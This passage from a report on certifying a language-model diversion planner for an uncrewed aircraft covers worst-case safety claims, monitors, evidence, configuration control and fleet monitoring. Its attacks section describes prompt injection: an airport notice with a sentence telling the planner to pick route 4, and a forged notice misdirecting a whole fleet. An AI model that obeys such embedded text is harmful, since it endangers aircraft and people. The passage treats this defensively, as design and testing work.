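Engineers can test the first claim without a language model. They replace the planner with a short program that behaves as badly as the interface allows. It picks the worst of the four routes, sends nonsense, sends nothing, or changes its choice at the worst moment. If the effect is never worse than minor in simulated emergencies, a language model connected the same way can't do more harm. There are only 16 possible sequences of route numbers, although engineers must also vary the timing of the change. A planner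 that could choose again every minute of a forty-minute diversion would have 4⁴⁰ sequences, or about 10²⁴. The maker's safety engineers would produce this evidence, and the authority would have to agree that the worst outcome is minor.

The claim fails if a listed route becomes unsafe after the check and nothing removes it. It also fails if the planner has another output that nobody counted, such as its written explanation to the supervisor. If the planner writes that the default airport has closed, the supervisor may override the conventional software and send the aircraft somewhere worse. The applicant could leave out explanations, or have conventional software supply every fact on the supervisor's screen.

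### Claim 2: the monitor and the recovery function are good enough for the hazard

If a bad diversion could be catastrophic, the software that checks the routes and the recovery function must both be developed to DAL A. The applicant would need to present the usual DO-178C and DO-254 evidence, an analysis of causes that could disable several parts at once, and flight tests of the recovery. The avionics supplier would produce this evidence, engineers who did not write the software would verify it, and the authority would audit it. Because no single failure is allowed to be catastrophic, the applicant would also need a second, independent check on the routes.

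This is familiar work, but it can fail when a requirement is missing. The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat et al., 2024) recommends a check that can find some of the gaps. It tests whether a set of requirements is "realizable", meaning that in every situation some output satisfies all of them. Suppose the route software must list only runways that are long enough when wet and that the aircraft can reach with 300 kilograms of fuel in reserve. These requirements do not contradict each other, but on some nights no runway meets both. The check would return such a night as a counterexample, and the engineers could then write a rule for an empty list. It would not find a condition that nobody wrote down, such as runway lights that go off at midnight.

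A false runway report could also defeat the claim if both checks relied on it.

### Claim 3: the planner does not overload the rest of the system

The applicant would still need to show that the planner works, even though the first claim allows for a planner that always chooses badly. A minor failure condition permits only a little extra work for the crew. A planner that failed in most emergencies would give the supervisor far more, and the first claim would no longer hold.

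The target can be modest; the planner might, for example, have to give a valid and reasonable answer in at least 19 of 20 diversions. By the 3/n rule, about 60 failure-free trials would support that figure, and a few hundred would allow for related scenarios that fail together. An independent group should write the scenarios and keep them unpublished, and the operator could add results from shadow operation on crewed flights.

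The applicant needs trials with several aircraft in the same weather, because a low overall failure rate can hide failures that happen at the same time. Suppose six aircraft encounter the same icing, and one confusing notice makes the planner fail on all of them. If the supervisor needs five minutes for each aircraft, the sixth has to wait 25 minutes. In the earlier fuel example, the aircraft could turn back only during the first 30 minutes, so the supervisor would finish with the sixth just as it became too late to turn back.

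### Claim 4: people can supervise it

For the first two claims, the supervisor has to respond to alerts, handle an empty list and take over when the software can't continue. This is much easier to demonstrate than noticing a bad choice, which neither claim depends on. The operator and human factors specialists would run simulator trials in which working supervisors, at the planned staffing level, handle several aircraft in trouble at once. To show with 95 percent confidence that supervisors respond correctly at least 90 percent of the time, they would need 29 trials without a mistake, each with a different person.

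The approval should state the maximum number of aircraft per supervisor. If the operator tested supervisors with five aircraft each and then gave them ten, the trials would no longer apply. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants what a system should not be used for. One good answer would be that the operator must not use the planner to justify employing fewer supervisors.

### NASA's list of evidence

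Agogino and colleagues sort the evidence for a learned component into six groups. Their list covers networks that were trained on labelled examples and do not change after training. Much of it also applies to the planner, mainly under the third claim, but every group needs an addition.

| NASA's group | Evidence for a conventional network | Addition for the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Operating context | The parameters of the ODD and their ranges | The kinds of free text that may enter the prompt |
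| Requirements | Precise, consistent and verifiable statements | Rules for scoring a choice when several are acceptable |
| Data | Complete, accurate and representative examples | Test scenarios that the model cannot have seen in training |
| Performance | Error rates linked to the aircraft's safety targets | Results for different wordings of the same emergency |
| Architecture | Monitors, fallbacks and filters for unsuitable inputs | The prompt, tool descriptions and retrieved documents |
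| Verification | Coverage, formal analysis and stress tests | Tests with text that tries to give the planner orders |

The report covers feedforward networks, in which information travels one way from input to output. A language model works like this for one token, but then it adds the token to its input and runs again. A result that holds for one pass may not hold for a plan of 500 tokens. The turboprop's planner could avoid this by answering with a single token, the number of the route, which would make it much more like the classifiers NASA had in mind. But it could not then work through the problem in writing first, so its choices would probably be worse. An applicant has some reason to accept this, since the third claim requires only moderate performance.

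Adaptive stress testing, one of the recommended methods, would suit the planner particularly well. A second program varies the conditions in a simulator and learns which variations bring the tested component closer to failure. It might change the wind, fuel state and order of fault messages until the planner picks a poor route. The method assumes that the component always responds the same way to the same input, so an applicant that has made its planner repeatable can use it. It is good at finding failures, but it can't estimate how often they will occur in service because it searches for bad cases.

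Agogino and colleagues do not consider how much evidence is enough for a component of a given criticality, so the applicant would have to propose its own thresholds, such as the 19 in 20 above, and agree on them with the regulator in an issue paper. Agogino and colleagues also call configuration management "paramount" and then set it aside, although for a language model it may be the requirement that rules out the most suppliers.

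### What belongs to the approved design

An approval applies to a fixed configuration, which for a conventional program means particular versions of the software and hardware. The planner's configuration would also include its weights and their number format, the program that runs the model, the standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the token limit, and any manuals that the software retrieves and adds to the prompt. The other parts can matter as much as the weights. In Ramos Silva and Burke's trials, one small model did much better with the same weights and a shorter list of commands.

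EASA's first concept paper, which the 2022 special condition made binding, already gave configuration management its own heading. In practice, the maker could record a digital fingerprint of every file, and the aircraft could check its files against them each time it starts. If one did not match, the planner would stay off and the aircraft would rely on its default airport.

A document that tells the planner how to decide is part of the design, even if the maker calls it something else. Weather reports and runway notices are inputs, so they can change freely. Airport databases fall between the two. They change every 28 days under an existing quality process, and the planner can use each new edition without a new approval if the format stays the same.

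A model that a supplier hosts and updates cannot qualify under these conditions. The applicant would not know which weights had produced a given output, and the supplier might change its server software without changing the model's name. A hosted model could qualify only if the supplier kept a frozen copy on dedicated machines, allowed audits, and agreed not to alter anything without the applicant's consent. The supplier would have to do this for as long as the aircraft flew, perhaps thirty years, but developers often retire a model within a year or two. Buying a copy of the weights would be simpler, if the supplier would sell one.

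The four claims determine how much the maker has to show again after a change.

| Change | What the maker must show again |
|---|---|
| New weights, or a different number format | All of claim 3, including response times |
| Edited instructions or tool descriptions | All of claim 3, because nobody can predict the effect from the text |
| New inference software or processor | Identical answers to recorded prompts, and response times; all of claim 3 if any answer differs |
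| A new manual for the planner to consult | The scenarios that use it, and a sample of the rest |
| The regular airport data update | Only the usual data checks |
| A new limit in the route software | Claim 2 for the changed code and claim 1 for its effects; claim 3 if the lists change |

Claims 1 and 2 still hold if the planner's weights change, because they already assume the worst possible planner. The maker could argue that new weights are a minor design change, which an approved European design organisation can approve without going to EASA. EASA might not accept this argument at first.

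The question already matters for simpler networks. In *Certifying the Future*, Evans (2025) reports on a panel at a business aviation convention where Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, an air taxi developer, hoped that makers could periodically update trained models without full recertification. He said regulators and industry would have to define the mechanism together, and called safe updating "the next big question".

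### Attacks on the planner

The safety assessment covers faults and mistakes, while a separate process, set out in DO-326A (ED-202A in Europe), covers attacks. The applicant identifies what an attacker could reach, works out how each attack could affect the aircraft, and grades the effect by severity, much as it would grade a failure condition. The applicant then adds protections and tests them. The standard covers unauthorised electronic interference, including forged data, but not physical attacks or radio jamming.

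The planner's files need the same protection as any other avionics software, such as digital signatures that the aircraft checks before loading the files. Language models are also vulnerable because they receive instructions and data as the same kind of text, so the planner might follow a sentence in an airport notice telling it to choose route 4. If somebody with a genuine account had filed the notice, it would be debatable whether the interference was unauthorised. A badly worded sentence could have the same effect by accident. The applicant should therefore include such text in both safety and security tests.

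The first claim already covers an attack on one aircraft, because an attacker in full control of the planner can do no more than the badly behaved program the engineers substituted for it. A fleet is more vulnerable, because one forged notice would reach every planner on the same night. It might send thirty aircraft to one small airport, where the last to arrive would have nowhere to go. The operator's ground software would have to limit how many aircraft can choose the same airport, and the applicant would have to assess that software too.

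Drones would also be subject to security requirements, although lighter ones. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) notes that the proposed Part 108 would require operators to have cybersecurity policies and would have the Transportation Security Administration vet some of their staff.

### Reporting problems and withdrawing the planner

Manufacturers already have to report serious defects to authorities. They generally have 24 hours in the United States after determining that a reportable failure occurred, and 72 hours in Europe after identifying a possible unsafe condition. A poor choice of airport from a list of safe ones might not count as either. EASA's suggested questions to applicants also cover declining performance, misuse and unexpected behaviour, so the special condition should specify which of these the manufacturer must report.

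The operator should immediately switch off every planner after certain events, including a planner command that reached the autopilot without passing the checks, an unsafe route on the list, or a configuration that did not match the approved one. Each of these would show that one of the first two claims was false.

A gradual decline is harder to detect. If a fleet makes 300 diversions a year and reviewers normally judge one choice in 100 to be poor, they should expect three poor choices a year. The operator could withdraw the planner if the count reached eight in a year. An unchanged planner would reach eight in only about 1 percent of years. If the rate of poor choices rose to 5 percent, the count would have a 98 percent chance of reaching eight within a year, but that is a long time to wait.

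An exercise on every flight would detect a rise in the planner's failure rate faster. The software could give the planner a simulated generator failure and record its answer without acting on it. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year in five-hour flights, would produce about 1,640 exercises a day. If the planner normally failed to give a valid answer in 1 percent of them, there would be about 16 failures a day, and a rise to 82 would be obvious immediately. The exercise would reveal problems with new airport data or an unfamiliar style of notice. It would be less informative about real emergencies, which involve combinations of faults that nobody would think to simulate.

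Withdrawing the planner would be less disruptive than grounding an aircraft. If losing the planner has only a minor effect, as the applicant claims, the operator can switch it off and keep flying with the default airports. An operator that couldn't do so would have good reason to doubt that claim.

### What certification practitioners say

Developers have started with much more limited uses of machine learning than a language-model planner. Evans reports that Collins Aerospace worked with the FAA for more than a year on its first certifiable machine learning component, which calculates the best cruising altitude. Kyle Ford of Collins said the purpose was to test the route to certification, since the function was not new. Joby uses machine learning for only three functions in its autonomy software, all for navigation or for detecting terrain and obstacles.

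The panel was optimistic about the FAA's willingness to consider new technology. Jon Damush of uAvionix, an avionics company, pointed to the phrase "in a manner acceptable to the Administrator", which appears throughout the regulations and lets the FAA approve a new technology if the applicant can demonstrate its safety. Wes Ryan of Northrop Grumman, who spent 20 years at the FAA, said the agency preferred to learn from concrete cases rather than regulate every possibility in advance. These speakers develop or sell such systems, so they have an interest in encouraging others to apply. Ryan also said that the difficulty was proving predictability rather than performance, which is a problem for language models because they lack predictability.

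In Europe, companies can explore an idea with EASA before applying, through Innovation Partnership Contracts. The agency uses these contracts to study real cases, including Boeing's automatic taxiing system and a language-model troubleshooting assistant from the Lufthansa Group. EASA is therefore willing to discuss language models with industry, though a troubleshooting assistant is very different from a planner that diverts an aircraft.

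Nobody appears to have published the cost of certifying a learned component. If a cruise altitude calculator took more than a year, the turboprop's planner would surely take longer. Most of the money would go on the route software, the monitor and the recovery function. Replacing the planner with a simple rule would avoid the cost of supporting the third claim, so a manufacturer would include the language model only if operators would pay for its better choices.
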